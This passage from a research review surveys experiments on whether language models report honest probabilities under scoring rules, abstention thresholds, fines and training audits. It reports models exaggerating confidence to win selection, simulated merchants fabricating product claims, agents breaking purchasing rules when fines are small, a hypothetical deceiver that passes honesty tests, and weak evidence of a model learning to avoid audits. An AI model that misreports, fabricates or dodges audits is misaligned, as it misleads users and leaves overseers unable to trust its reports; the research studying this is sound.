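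One test checks whether a model's reported probability reflects all the information that affects its decision. Suppose a model reports a 0.6 probability of a condition for each of 100 patients and diagnoses it in 50 of them. If 60% of each group have the condition, the diagnoses add no information to the reports. If 80% of the diagnosed patients have it and only 40% of the others do, the diagnoses used information that was missing from the reports.

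All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test. To measure how much information the reports left out, Yamin and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the true diagnosis, first from the reports alone and then from the reports and decisions together. Adding the decisions reduced the prediction error by an average of 15% for Llama and by 5% to 6% for the other models. For DeepSeek and for GPT-5 at minimal reasoning, the true reduction could be zero, given the uncertainty. Correcting the reports for miscalibration did not remove the extra information in the decisions.

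Another test checks whether a model's decisions follow the probabilities it reports. As the probability rises, the model should move towards actions that are more valuable if the patient has the condition. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly showed this pattern, and six were consistent with a weaker version in which decisions never move the wrong way. Llama's decisions on the fever task moved the wrong way.

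Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model passes both tests, a roughly rational decision maker who believed the reported probabilities could make the same decisions. They also note that a sophisticated enough deceiver could pass. Suppose a model adds 0.1 to every belief before reporting it, in a task where its beliefs never exceed 0.9, and diagnoses a condition whenever it believes the probability is above 0.5. It passes both tests, because its reports contain the same information as its beliefs, leaving its decisions nothing to add, and higher reports still go with more diagnoses. The tests can't distinguish it from an honest model that diagnoses the condition only when it believes the probability is above 0.6.

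The tests can't distinguish these two models because they assume nothing about how a model weighs a missed diagnosis against a false alarm. The true diagnoses would show that the reports were 0.1 too high, but an honest model whose beliefs were 0.1 too high would produce the same record.

A language model may also lack a single belief for its report to match. Yamin and colleagues asked language models directly for the probability of a condition and then calculated it from the models' answers about subgroups of patients. For example, if a model estimates that half of a group exercises, and that diabetes affects 10% of those who exercise and 30% of those who don't, it should estimate that 20% of the whole group has diabetes. The models' direct and calculated answers often disagreed, by substantially more than those of a statistical model trained on the true probabilities. No language model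 was consistently the most coherent.

### A threshold for answering

In other experiments, the prompt states the scores for answering a question and for abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, observe that most tests of language models give no credit for abstaining, so a guess never scores lower than an abstention. They propose stating in the prompt that a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t, a number between 0 and 1. If a model assigns its answer a probability p of being correct, its expected score is p for answering and t for abstaining, so it should answer only if p is above t.

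For example, a model that assigns its answer a 0.6 chance of being correct should answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.75. If it answers at 0.75, its expected score is 0.60, instead of the 0.75 it would get for abstaining. The same rule can be written as a penalty that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for an abstention, and deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the threshold. The deduction is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9.

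This rule is a proper score, but not a strictly proper one. At a threshold of 0.75, models that believe 0.1 and 0.7 should both abstain, so the decision shows only which side of the threshold the belief is on. Using many thresholds gives a finer measure, since the Brier score combines such decisions at every cut-off, as explained earlier. If a model reports r and someone applies the rule on its behalf at thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1, its average score is

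r × y + (1 − r²) / 2

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is half the Brier score plus an amount that depends only on whether the answer is correct. A model that follows the rule at every threshold therefore reveals the same belief through its decisions as it would by honestly reporting a probability under the Brier score.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether 12 checkpoints follow the rule. They are versions of four openly available models, OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, from three stages of their training, and have between 3 and 8 billion parameters. In the main comparison, each answered 500 short factual questions with no stated rule and with thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. In half of the conditions, Moon also added a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". The average abstention rates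 were:

| Prompt | No rule | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models abstain more, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. The models therefore responded to the presence of a rule about abstaining, but not to the number in it.

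Changing the wording also had larger effects than changing the threshold. Without the "I abstain" line, the models abstained 35% of the time under one paraphrase of the rule and 10% under another, both with a threshold of 0.75. When told to say "I don't know" if they did not know, with no threshold, they abstained 55% of the time.

### Could these decisions still be honest?

A model can abstain at a constant rate even if it follows the threshold. If it believed that nearly all of its answers had less than a 50% chance of being correct, it should abstain on nearly all questions at every threshold Moon used. With the "I abstain" line, OLMo 3's final version abstained on 97% of questions at a threshold of 0.5. It might have been following the rule with very low confidence in its answers.

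The model's stated confidence contradicts this. When Moon had it answer every question and then asked how likely each answer was to be correct, it gave a probability of at least 90% for 93% of its answers. Its stated confidence and its abstentions therefore can't both reflect the same beliefs. The stated confidence was too high, since the 12 checkpoints were right on only 35% to 61% of questions when they had to answer, but abstaining almost every time was too cautious.

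Without the "I abstain" line, individual decisions were also inconsistent. A model with fixed beliefs that follows the rule should never decline a question at one threshold and then answer it at a higher one. On average, the checkpoints did this or otherwise reversed themselves on 13.5% of questions across five thresholds, and OLMo 3's final version did so on 40%. Some reversals may come from noise, or from the stated threshold changing what a model believes about its answer.

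The checkpoints also seem to have contained information about their own accuracy that did not affect their decisions. Moon asked them whether their proposed answers were correct and used the probability they gave to "true" as a proxy for their belief. Moon corrected this proxy using known answers, then compared it with the threshold outside the model to decide whether to answer. At a threshold of 0.5, this method answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right, whereas the checkpoints with the "I abstain" line answered only 7%. The correction did not always transfer to new kinds of question. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and used it on another at a threshold of 0.75, the method did worse than always abstaining.

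### Giving the model the probability

A model might fail to follow the rule because it can't estimate its chance of being correct, or because it doesn't use the threshold. To separate these explanations, Moon gave the checkpoints a question, their own earlier answer and a statement such as "The probability that the candidate answer is correct is 80%". They then had to either give the answer or abstain under a stated threshold.

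A model that states a probability of 80% should answer when the threshold is 0.5 and abstain when it is 0.9. At 20% it should abstain at both thresholds, and at 95% it should answer at both. Moon measured how much raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 reduced the chance of answering in cases where the right decision changes, then subtracted the reduction in cases where it doesn't. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037.

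A model that applies the right thresholds still scores low on this measure if it switches only gradually from abstaining to answering. Moon calculates a score of 0.22 for one such model and 0.05 for another that switches more gradually. OLMo 3's final version did respond to the threshold, but only slightly. When the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the stated probability at which the model was equally likely to answer or abstain rose from about 0.55 to about 0.68.

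The checkpoints did better on an abstract version with no real question or answer, where they averaged 0.18. The Tulu 3 checkpoints scored between 0.30 and 0.51 on this version, but no more than about 0.05 when they were shown their own answers. In the version with real answers, Tulu 3 weighted its own estimate of whether an answer was correct about as heavily as the stated probability. A model therefore does not always adopt a stated probability as its belief, and it does so more easily in a problem about urns than in a trivia question for which it already has an estimate.

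Models that followed the rule when given a probability did not always follow it when answering questions in the ordinary way. Among the larger models Moon tested, Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31 with supplied probabilities, though on only 20 questions. When they answered ordinary questions with the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

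### Stronger models and other wordings

Kalai and colleagues found a clearer response from four stronger models: GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They tested these models on 4,326 factual questions and found that they abstained more as the threshold rose. They still answered too often at the higher thresholds. Moon quotes their average scores on the penalty scale, where always abstaining would earn 0:

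| Model | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| Grok 4 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | −1.01 |
| GPT-5 | −0.31 | −1.34 |

Kalai and colleagues interpret the negative scores as overconfidence. A model that believes each of its answers has a 95% chance of being correct should answer at a threshold of 0.9, but if only 80% are correct, it will average −1 per answer. It has followed the rule and acted on its beliefs, but it is overconfident. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model ignored the rule or was dishonest. The rise in abstention is better evidence that the model used the threshold.

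But the models may have been following an instruction rather than responding to the score. The prompt that Kalai and colleagues used, which Moon copied, gives the points for abstaining and also includes an instruction to abstain if the model's chance of being correct is below the threshold. A model that follows instructions would abstain more as the threshold rises even if the prompt did not mention a score.

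Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, used such an instruction with no score. They gave 1,000 multiple-choice questions to GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma 3, and told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. Otherwise, the models were to abstain by choosing the option to ask an expert system for help. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was far too cautious. When its confidence, measured from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers, was 80%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of about 46%. According to Moon, it abstained on 47% of questions even at a threshold of 10%.

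Gemma barely responded to the same instruction, abstaining on less than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues then tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's later response to the threshold is partly a result of this selection, since the original instruction had almost the same meaning but little effect.

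Kumaran and colleagues also showed that Gemma's internal confidence influences its decisions. They compared its internal activity on questions where it was more or less confident and used the difference to raise or lower its confidence. Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time at the strongest reduction and 7% at the strongest increase. In all four models, the confidence they stated in words helped predict abstention even after accounting for the measure based on answer probabilities. This suggests that neither belief proxy alone captures what guides a model's decisions.

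Moon summarises three other studies, which had mixed results. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025), Cheng-Kuang Wu and colleagues told models the rewards and penalties for answering multiple-choice questions. Strong models declined to answer more often as the penalty for errors grew, but did not maximise their expected reward. They chose better when the researchers had them answer the question, estimate their confidence and calculate the expected reward in separate steps. This suggests that some models fail to maximise their expected reward because they don't combine these steps, even though they can perform each one.

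*RiskEval* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, found that abstention hardly changed with the stated penalty. Abstaining whenever the models' stated confidence fell below the threshold would have earned more points than their own decisions did. In *I-CALM* (2026), Zong and colleagues found that the reward for abstaining had much more influence than the penalty for errors. In Moon's experiment, the threshold is the reward for abstaining, and raising it had almost no effect. Moon suggests that models may respond to whether abstaining earns anything but not to how much it earns.

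### Tips and threats

Promising a model payment is another way to describe a consequence that does not exist. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?*, tested eight such additions to a prompt, including tips of a thousand or a trillion dollars, a threat to punch the model and a warning that it would be shut down if it failed. They gave five models from OpenAI and Google 198 doctoral-level science questions and 100 engineering questions, and asked each question 25 times under every prompt.

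None of the tips or threats reliably improved accuracy. On the science questions, five of the 40 comparisons with the ordinary prompt were statistically significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about two, and the effects were generally small. On the engineering questions, ten were significant. One prompt, which told the model it needed money for its mother's cancer treatment, raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash by almost 10 percentage points. The shutdown warning, written as an email, made both Gemini models less accurate because they sometimes replied to the email instead of answering the question.

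This study measured only accuracy. The models chose answers without reporting probabilities, so it can't show whether a tip would bring a model's stated confidence closer to its belief. The result does suggest one difference from people, who forecast inflation better for a bonus because it made them more attentive. The promise of a tip did not generally make these models more accurate, perhaps because they were already doing as much as they could in the time they had, or because the money was of no use to them or the promise was not credible.

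### Already honest, or indifferent to the score?

If telling a model that it will be graded with the Brier score doesn't change its reports, the model may already have been reporting its beliefs, or it may have ignored the announcement. In the second case, its reports could be honest or dishonest. The results for GPT-5 and DeepSeek in Yamin and colleagues' experiment fit both explanations.

Moon's results suggest that small open models are indifferent, at least to the exact threshold, which they barely used even when told the probability. Llama 4 Scout changed its reports when told they would be scored by squared error, so its reports under the two prompts can't both have been honest unless the announcement also changed what it believed, for example by making it consider the case more carefully.

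The case for honesty is strongest for GPT-5, but the evidence is still weak. GPT-5 changed its behaviour with the threshold in Kalai and colleagues' tests, so it can use a rule stated in a prompt, and its medical reports contained most of the information that its decisions revealed. But the threshold rule came with an instruction about when to abstain, whereas the squared-error announcement did not tell GPT-5 which number to report. GPT-5 might follow instructions closely without adjusting its answers to improve its score.

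A better experiment would use situations where a model that follows the score, a model that ignores it and an honest model give different answers. One way is to announce an improper score, such as the absolute error discussed earlier, which would lead a model that follows the score to report 1 when its probability is 0.6. Yamin and colleagues wrote a prompt announcing this score, but their table of prompt comparisons covers only squared error.

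Another experiment gives the model a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a model believes an event has a probability of 0.6, and the prompt offers it 0.1 × r points for reporting a probability of r, whether or not the event happens. The table shows what three kinds of model would report, assuming that a model with nothing to gain reports its belief.

| Model | Brier score | Absolute error | Benefit, no score | Benefit and Brier score |
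|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reports its belief | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Maximises all the points the prompt offers | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Wants the benefit but ignores scores | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

All three models report 0.6 when the prompt announces only a Brier score, as in Yamin and colleagues' experiment. Only the model that maximises its points becomes more honest when the Brier score is added to the benefit. It is also the only one that would claim certainty to get a good absolute-error score, so its honesty would depend on people always giving it a proper score.

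An urn problem like those described earlier would let the experimenter know the model's belief. The experiment would also need a group that is asked only to be accurate, and it should not tell the model what to report. Averaging the signed changes over many problems would show whether announcing Brier scoring brings exaggerated reports back towards the known probability.

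## Experiments that tie a language model's report to selection, penalties or audits

When Yamin and colleagues told models about a squared-error score, the models had nothing to gain from a false probability. Five studies from 2026 give language models a reason to misreport or break a rule, a penalty for doing so, or both. Three mostly just describe these consequences in a prompt. In the fourth, a merchant's rating and sales fall during a simulation, and in the fifth, audits change the reward that trains the model.

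### Six agents and two places

In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, six agents each offered documents in answer to a search query, and a platform used only the documents from the two agents that reported the highest confidence. Two agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and four on smaller Qwen3 models. Before learning of any payoff, each agent stated how likely its documents were to be relevant, which serves as a proxy for its belief. The same model then gave a final probability under one of three prompts. The first repeated the question, the second offered a benefit of 1 for being selected, and the third offered that benefit plus a Brier score with a weight of 1. Under the third prompt, a random 30% of reports would be scored, with the weight raised to compensate.

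The experiment covered 200 queries, or 1,200 reports per prompt. The last column of the table includes only agents whose first answer was too low to win a place.

| Prompt | Average change from neutral | Agents that crossed the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 0% |
| Benefit for selection | +0.218 | 95.8% |
| Benefit and Brier score | +0.070 | 51.6% |

Adding the Brier score removed about two-thirds of the exaggeration, but half of the agents still crossed the cutoff. Even so, the agents were more honest than they would have been if they had maximized their payoffs. The prize and the score weight were both 1, so by the threshold formula given earlier, any lie that won a place raised the agent's expected payoff. An agent that believed 0.2 and had to report 0.7 to win a place would lose 0.25 in expected score and gain 1 from the prize.

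The agents that stayed below the cutoff may have been reluctant to exaggerate or misjudged the trade-off. They may also have taken the mention of a score as a request for accuracy, as respondents did in the political surveys. Zhou and colleagues didn't include a prompt that offered the benefit and asked for accuracy without mentioning a score, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

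The belief proxy was also noisy. When asked again neutrally, the agents gave answers that differed from their first ones by 0.185 on average. This noise doesn't explain the shift of 0.218 relative to the neutral answers (95% confidence interval 0.196 to 0.249).

### Does a calculator make a weak score weaker?

In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues gave the agents a tool that listed the expected payoff of every permitted report but didn't mark the best one. The agents still chose what to submit. The researchers compared the benefit plus Brier score with two payment rules from the theory of penalties. One deducts the benefit of selection, and the other also adds the pivot charge for displacing a rival.

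| Payment rule | Average distance from belief proxy | Agents that crossed the cutoff | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit and Brier score | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0.27 |
| Benefit deducted | 0.007 | 2.1% | 0.59 |
| Benefit deducted, pivot charge added | 0.014 | 0.8% | 0.60 |

With the Brier score alone, 75.3% of agents crossed the cutoff, compared with 51.6% in the experiment without the calculator. A score this small may deter agents only until they work out how little it reduces their payoff. Zhou and colleagues also gave the agents' beliefs to a program that always chose the report with the highest payoff. Its reports differed from the beliefs by 0.361 on average when its payoff came only from selection, and by 0.354 when its payoff also included the Brier score. The score made almost no difference to this program, partly because the program broke ties by choosing the lowest report,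 even when no score penalised higher ones.

The two experiments with language models differ in more than the calculator. Agents with the calculator also saw their rivals' reports and chose from a fixed menu of reports. An agent that sees a rival at 0.65 needs no calculation to know that 0.66 would win. Because Zhou and colleagues didn't test the calculator with the selection benefit alone, we can't tell how much exaggeration the Brier score prevented in that setting. Showing agents their rivals' reports without the payoffs would separate the effect of calculating from the effect of knowing the cutoff.

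Under the other two payment rules, the platform deducts the benefit, so the honest report has the highest payoff on the calculator's list and an agent only has to find the largest number. The agents did this 93.7% of the time under the simpler rule and 86.7% of the time with the pivot charge. Zhou and colleagues didn't test either rule without the calculator, and without it agents might not realise that lying no longer raised their payoff.

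Both rules also require the platform to know how much being selected is worth to an agent. In simulations with the payoff-maximising program, when that figure was off by 5%, the platform made the same selection as it would have from honest reports on 46.5% of queries with the pivot charge and about 15% without it.

Honest reports were not necessarily good forecasts. The Qwen models' first answers had average Brier scores of 0.43 and 0.47, well short of the 0.75 that an agent gets by always answering 50%. DeepSeek's first answers scored 0.86. Yet when the program maximised payoffs under the Brier score, it moved DeepSeek's reports by 0.67 on average and the Qwen models' reports by only about 0.20. An agent that correctly doubts its documents may have to lie more to overtake overconfident rivals. Zhou and colleagues warn against concluding that DeepSeek is more strategic, because the size of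 the lie depends on how far the belief is from the cutoff.

### Forecasts about a model's own answers

Zhang and colleagues study reports in which a model forecasts its own behavior. A model that gives a factor an importance of 0.7 is in effect forecasting a 70% chance that its answer would change if that factor were replaced. An auditor can test this forecast at will by replacing the factor, which Zhang and colleagues did three times for each one.

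A model may also know little about what influences its answers, so a wrong report need not be dishonest. In one case, a DeepSeek model said that a ten-paragraph text did not contain the answer to a question, and reported that only one paragraph had influenced this reply. But the reply changed whichever paragraph the auditors replaced. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to mistaken introspection. The audit may also have been partly at fault, because it required answers to match exactly and would have counted a reworded refusal as a change.

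To test the incentives without this complication, Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that chose the report with the best expected score. They ran it on 4,000 cases from five language models and four sets of questions on arithmetic, social bias, reading and common sense.

| How the auditor chooses factors | Reported accurately | Reported as zero despite having influence | Exaggerated |
|---|---|---|---|
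| In proportion to reported importance | 63.1% | 36.9% | 0% |
| In proportion, with a bonus for reported factors | 36.5% | 0.4% | 63.1% |
| Independently of the report | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The first row makes the program look more honest than it was. The program reported zero for every factor, and the figures imply that this was correct for 63.1% of them because they had no measured influence. With the bonus, it exaggerated the influence of every factor that had none. Under the mixed rule described earlier, with a 10% even share, about 98% of the program's reports were accurate.

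The language models did not optimise in this way unless the researchers calculated the expected rewards for them. Zhang and colleagues described an audit rule and offered a menu of reports, including the accurate one, zero for every factor and high values for every factor. In one version, the menu listed the expected reward for each report and the prompt told the model to pick the highest, so the model only had to find the largest number in a list. The models then almost always chose zero for every factor under the proportional rule and the accurate report under the independent rule.

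In the other version, the models saw the audit rule without the rewards and had to work out which report would earn the highest reward. They responded much less to the change of rule, even though they were told that an auditor using the proportional rule would almost never check a factor rated zero. But to choose the accurate report in this version, a model must also know what influenced its answer. Without that knowledge, it could understand the rule, try to maximize its reward and still choose wrongly.

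Zhang and colleagues also had the models play repeated rounds, in which they saw their running score and the results of each audit. The models reported zero more often and gave less accurate reports under the proportional rule than under the independent rule. In a 20-round version with the two strongest models, this gap appeared early and persisted. The models may have been learning the incentive, but the two rules also gave them different information. A model that reports zero for a factor under the proportional rule rarely finds out whether the factor mattered, while audits under the independent rule keep correcting its mistakes.

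### A small fine can be worse than none

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, found that a small penalty can deter less than no penalty, though in theory it should deter at least as well. They gave twelve language models the role of a company's purchasing assistant and asked which of five suppliers should provide printer toner. A state regulation covered purchases from suppliers without an environmental certificate. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800 and had no certificate, while the cheapest certified one charged $5,200 and delivered more slowly.

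The prompt described the regulation as mandatory or optional, or mentioned it without saying what it required. It either left out enforcement or described a random audit with one of three fines. Each model answered every version of the prompt 25 times. The table shows the average share of the models' recommendations that went to a certified supplier.

| Wording of the rule | No fine mentioned | $2,400, audit "unlikely" | $4,800, audit "possible" | $7,200, audit "likely" |
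|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required | 98% | 84% | 95% | 99% |
| Mentioned | 70% | 45% | 84% | 92% |
| Optional | 15% | 34% | 56% | 73% |

Even if it were certain to be imposed, a fine of $2,400 would only have cancelled the saving, so an assistant that cared only about cost would ignore the smallest fine. It would also ignore a rule with no fine, yet the models nearly always followed the rule when the prompt called it a requirement and mentioned no fine. Okamoto and colleagues conclude that stating a small fine turns an obligation into a price. They compare this with Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine is a Price* (2000), in which parents collected their children late more often after a day-care centre introduced a fine.

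When the rule was optional, the small fine raised compliance from 15% to 34%. The fine seems to have given the models a reason to follow a rule they would otherwise have ignored, but made them less likely to follow one they would otherwise have treated as binding.

The required version gives the clearest evidence, because its prompts with and without a fine differ only in the sentences about enforcement. In the other two versions, adding a fine also removed some wording, such as a remark that the legal department wanted staff to be aware of the regulation. Most of the drop in the required version came from three models. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34%, Gemma 4 from 100% to 48% and GLM 4.7 Flash from 83% to 62%, while five of the twelve models stayed at 100%.

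We can't tell from this experiment whether the size of a fine matters more than the chance of an audit, because both rose together. The models saw the chance only in words such as "unlikely", which Okamoto and colleagues treat as 20% in their own calculations. With the percentages they assigned, the expected fines are $480, $2,400 and $5,760.

News of a fine had a large effect on some models. When the regulation was only mentioned and the fine was small, Grok 4.1 Fast chose a certified supplier 8% of the time, compared with 92% when the employee added that another office had just been fined. An example of enforcement may be more convincing than a description of it. However, the employee also gave the fine as $4,800, twice the amount in the prompt, and said that the legal department wanted people to keep it in mind.

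If the same pattern held for forecasts, a small score weight could make a model less honest than no weight. But the models in this experiment could break the rule without lying. In 96% of the 6,743 violations that Okamoto and colleagues classified, the model mentioned the rule or its enforcement while recommending an uncertified supplier. A model that openly treats a purchasing rule as a cost may still be reluctant to state a probability it doesn't believe.

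### When the consequence is only a sentence

In these three studies, nobody paid, fined or retrained the models. Zhou and colleagues add a Brier score to a benefit for selection by adding a sentence to the prompt. The change in the reports shows the effect of that sentence, which may differ from the effect of a real score.

The limit matters less if the model believes the prompt, since an agent that wrongly expects a consequence may report as if it were real. But a model can also respond to these prompts without expecting or wanting anything. Zhang and colleagues told their models to maximise expected reward, so a model that follows instructions would try to do so even if it did not care about the reward. In the purchasing experiment, the company would pay the fine and the prompt asked the assistant to keep costs down, so a model that weighed the fine against the saving may have been following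 that instruction.

The problem is worst when the score has no consequence. An experimenter could tell one group of models that their pay depends on the Brier score and another that nothing depends on it. Unless someone acts on the first group's scores, both groups are in the same position, and any difference between them comes from the wording. None of the three studies included this comparison, since none told a model that its score would have no effect.

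Experimenters can get around this by making the consequence happen during the experiment and including it in the model's input, or by using the score to train the model.

### Merchants that lose their reputation

Yang, Wang and colleagues used the first approach in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026). They had language models write product listings for competing merchants in a simulated market. Each merchant saw some of a product's true attributes and its rivals' listings, and could add claims of its own. Buyers preferred listings with more attractive attributes. Misled buyers sometimes complained, as did a few satisfied ones, and the platform lowered a merchant's rating when complaints exceeded a set level. Merchants with lower ratings sold less.

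Yang and colleagues counted an added claim as fabricated if it was missing from the product's full record. They did not count a correct guess as fabrication, even though the merchant had no basis for it. The measure therefore shows how often added claims were false, and only indirectly how often the model said something it didn't believe.

Asking merchants to be honest did little. When the prompt also pressed them to win at all costs, they fabricated between 43% and 93% of the claims they added, depending on the model and which of six honesty instructions it received. The most effective instruction was a warning that lying would damage the merchant's reputation. With this warning, GPT-4.1-mini fabricated 48% of its added claims and Gemini 2.5 Flash 43%, but Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 still fabricated 81% and 72%.

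To find out whether an actual loss would work better, Yang and colleagues compared four groups of merchants over six rounds:

| Group | Did complaints lower the rating? | Note added to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | None |
| B | No | General advice to reflect |
| C | Yes | The same general advice |
| D | Yes | A reminder about rating and sales, after the rating fell |

In group D, the merchant received a reminder to reconsider whatever might have reduced its rating and sales, but the reminder didn't mention honesty. Groups B and C received the general advice in the same rounds.

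The penalty had almost no effect without the reminder. Groups B and C fabricated at about the same rate, so merchants whose ratings and sales were falling went on inventing claims. In a version where the reminder stayed in the prompt after the first fall, group D's fabrication rate was about 0.6 lower than group B's for Gemma and Llama, which fabricated most, and 0.17 and 0.34 lower for the other two models. If the reminder appeared only in rounds after a fall, merchants started fabricating again when their ratings recovered.

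Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interested honesty, because the merchants stopped lying once lying lost them sales. However, no group received group D's reminder without a penalty, so comparing groups C and D shows that the reminder works with a penalty, but not whether it needs one. Yang and colleagues mention that a version of the reminder shown in every round made merchants honest whether or not their ratings could fall. The penalty may therefore have mattered mainly because it determined when the reminder appeared.

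Under the penalty alone, the models gave reasons that involved correcting their own behaviour in 27% to 69% of cases, depending on the model, but still fabricated about half of their added claims. When the researchers also explained in every round that fabrication lowers ratings and that lower ratings reduce sales, the models gave such reasons in 62% to 80% of cases and fabricated only 6% to 31% of their added claims. A model's stated concern about a penalty is therefore a poor guide to how much the penalty affects its behaviour.

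This study only partly overcomes the limit of the prompt-based experiments. The ratings and sales did fall, and the losses carried over into later rounds. But the merchants saw these losses as numbers in their next prompt, and the models themselves did not change.

Mistaken complaints also made it hard to penalise liars without hurting honest merchants. A strong penalty on every complaint left honest merchants with 91% of their sales. They kept all their sales when the platform ignored complaints up to roughly the level that satisfied buyers make by mistake.

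### Audits that change the model

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) made audits part of training in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, so the audits had real consequences whatever the model believed. They trained small language models to write responses that score well with a reward model, a second model that stands in for human judgment. A response can score well without being good, and the reward it earns that way is a side benefit.

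Before adding audits, Wang and colleagues showed how strongly this side benefit shapes what a model says. They asked language models ordinary factual questions and questions about studies, towns and companies that don't exist. Before training, the models invented details about the nonexistent things in 83% and 95% of cases and left 10% and 21% of the factual questions unanswered. The researchers then trained them with reward models that didn't check facts, without telling them what earned a higher score. One reward model gave higher scores to confident details, and language models trained on it invented details in 97% to 100% of cases. The other gave higher scores to signs of diligence. Language models trained on it invented details in only 17% and 30% of cases, but left 67% and 98% of the factual questions unanswered, usually by explaining how to look up the answer.

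In the audit experiment, Wang and colleagues checked a random share of responses during training. An unaudited response earned the ordinary reward. An audited one earned the average rating from two larger, more reliable reward models, minus a fine if the ordinary reward exceeded that average by more than a set margin. The researchers varied the audit probability and adjusted the fine to keep the product of the two constant. According to the theory of random audits, this should leave a risk-neutral agent's incentive unchanged.

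They then had two other language models judge each trained model's responses against those it gave before this training. The table shows how often the judges preferred the new responses.

| Chance of an audit | Size of the fine | New response preferred |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | None | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.8% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Frequent small fines worked better than rare large ones. The share rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the chance of an audit (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.5 points). Most of the improvement came as that chance rose from 2% to 5%. Raising it from 5% to 20% required four times as many audits and added less than a point.

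Wang and colleagues attribute part of this result to how the models learn. Each training step used 512 responses, so at a 2% audit rate only about ten were audited. A few of these received enormous fines and dominated the update, which made the training signal very noisy. A scheme that preserves the expected incentive can still train a model badly if its penalties are too rare and too large. Risk aversion would not explain the result, because rare large fines should deter a risk-averse agent more.

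More frequent audits also gave the models more of the reliable ratings to learn from. To test whether this explained the improvement, Wang and colleagues ran audits at a 5% rate without fines. The judges preferred the new responses 68.0% of the time, so better ratings alone produced about a third of the gain at that rate. The researchers didn't repeat this check at 20%, where the models received four times as many reliable ratings, so the fines may account for less of the gain there.

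This is the only one of the five studies in which the consequence does not depend on what the model reads. However, it measured the quality of the responses, not the honesty of probabilities, and Wang and colleagues asked only models trained without audits their questions about nonexistent things.

They also tested a rule that audited a response whenever the ordinary reward model rated it much higher than another reward model did. The judges preferred the new responses 73.1% of the time, but the rule audited 8.2% of responses instead of the planned 5%, and the improvement per audit was about the same as with random audits. There was also weak evidence that the model had learned to avoid audits. The number of responses just below the audit threshold was 3.7% higher than expected, compared with 0.1% under random audits, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 7.6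 percentage points. If the effect is real, the model learned to avoid audits from the rewards alone, without a description of the rule or a table of payoffs.

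## Studies that train models on the score

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* changed the models themselves, so its audits could work without any mention of a penalty in the prompt. Several teams have likewise trained language models on proper scores, mostly to make them less overconfident on factual and mathematical questions. These studies measure calibration and accuracy, and drawing conclusions about honesty from them requires further argument.

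### How a score changes a model

In reinforcement learning, a model answers a question several times and states how likely each answer is to be correct. A program checks each answer and calculates a reward from the stated probability and whether the answer was correct. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

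Suppose a model gets 60% of a certain kind of question right, and sometimes reports a confidence of 0.9 and sometimes 0.6. When its answer is right, a report of 0.9 gets a Brier score of 0.99 and 0.6 gets 0.84, so training favours 0.9. When its answer is wrong, the scores are 0.19 and 0.64, so training favours 0.6, and by a wider margin. Over many questions 0.6 averages 0.76 and 0.9 averages 0.67, so training gradually makes 0.6 the usual report, even if the model neither wants a high score nor knows that anyone calculates one.

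When 60% of a model's answers are right, training on the score favours a report of 0.6. A model that believed 0.9 would therefore learn to report 0.6, whereas a person who believed 0.9 and wanted a high score would report 0.9. If the model's belief stayed at 0.9, training would make it better calibrated but less honest. If training lowered the belief as well, the model's report could be honest throughout, and the calibration figures would look the same.

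### Three ways to train stated confidence

Ordinary training gives a model 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards*, by Damani, Puri and colleagues, subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence:

reward = c − (confidence − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

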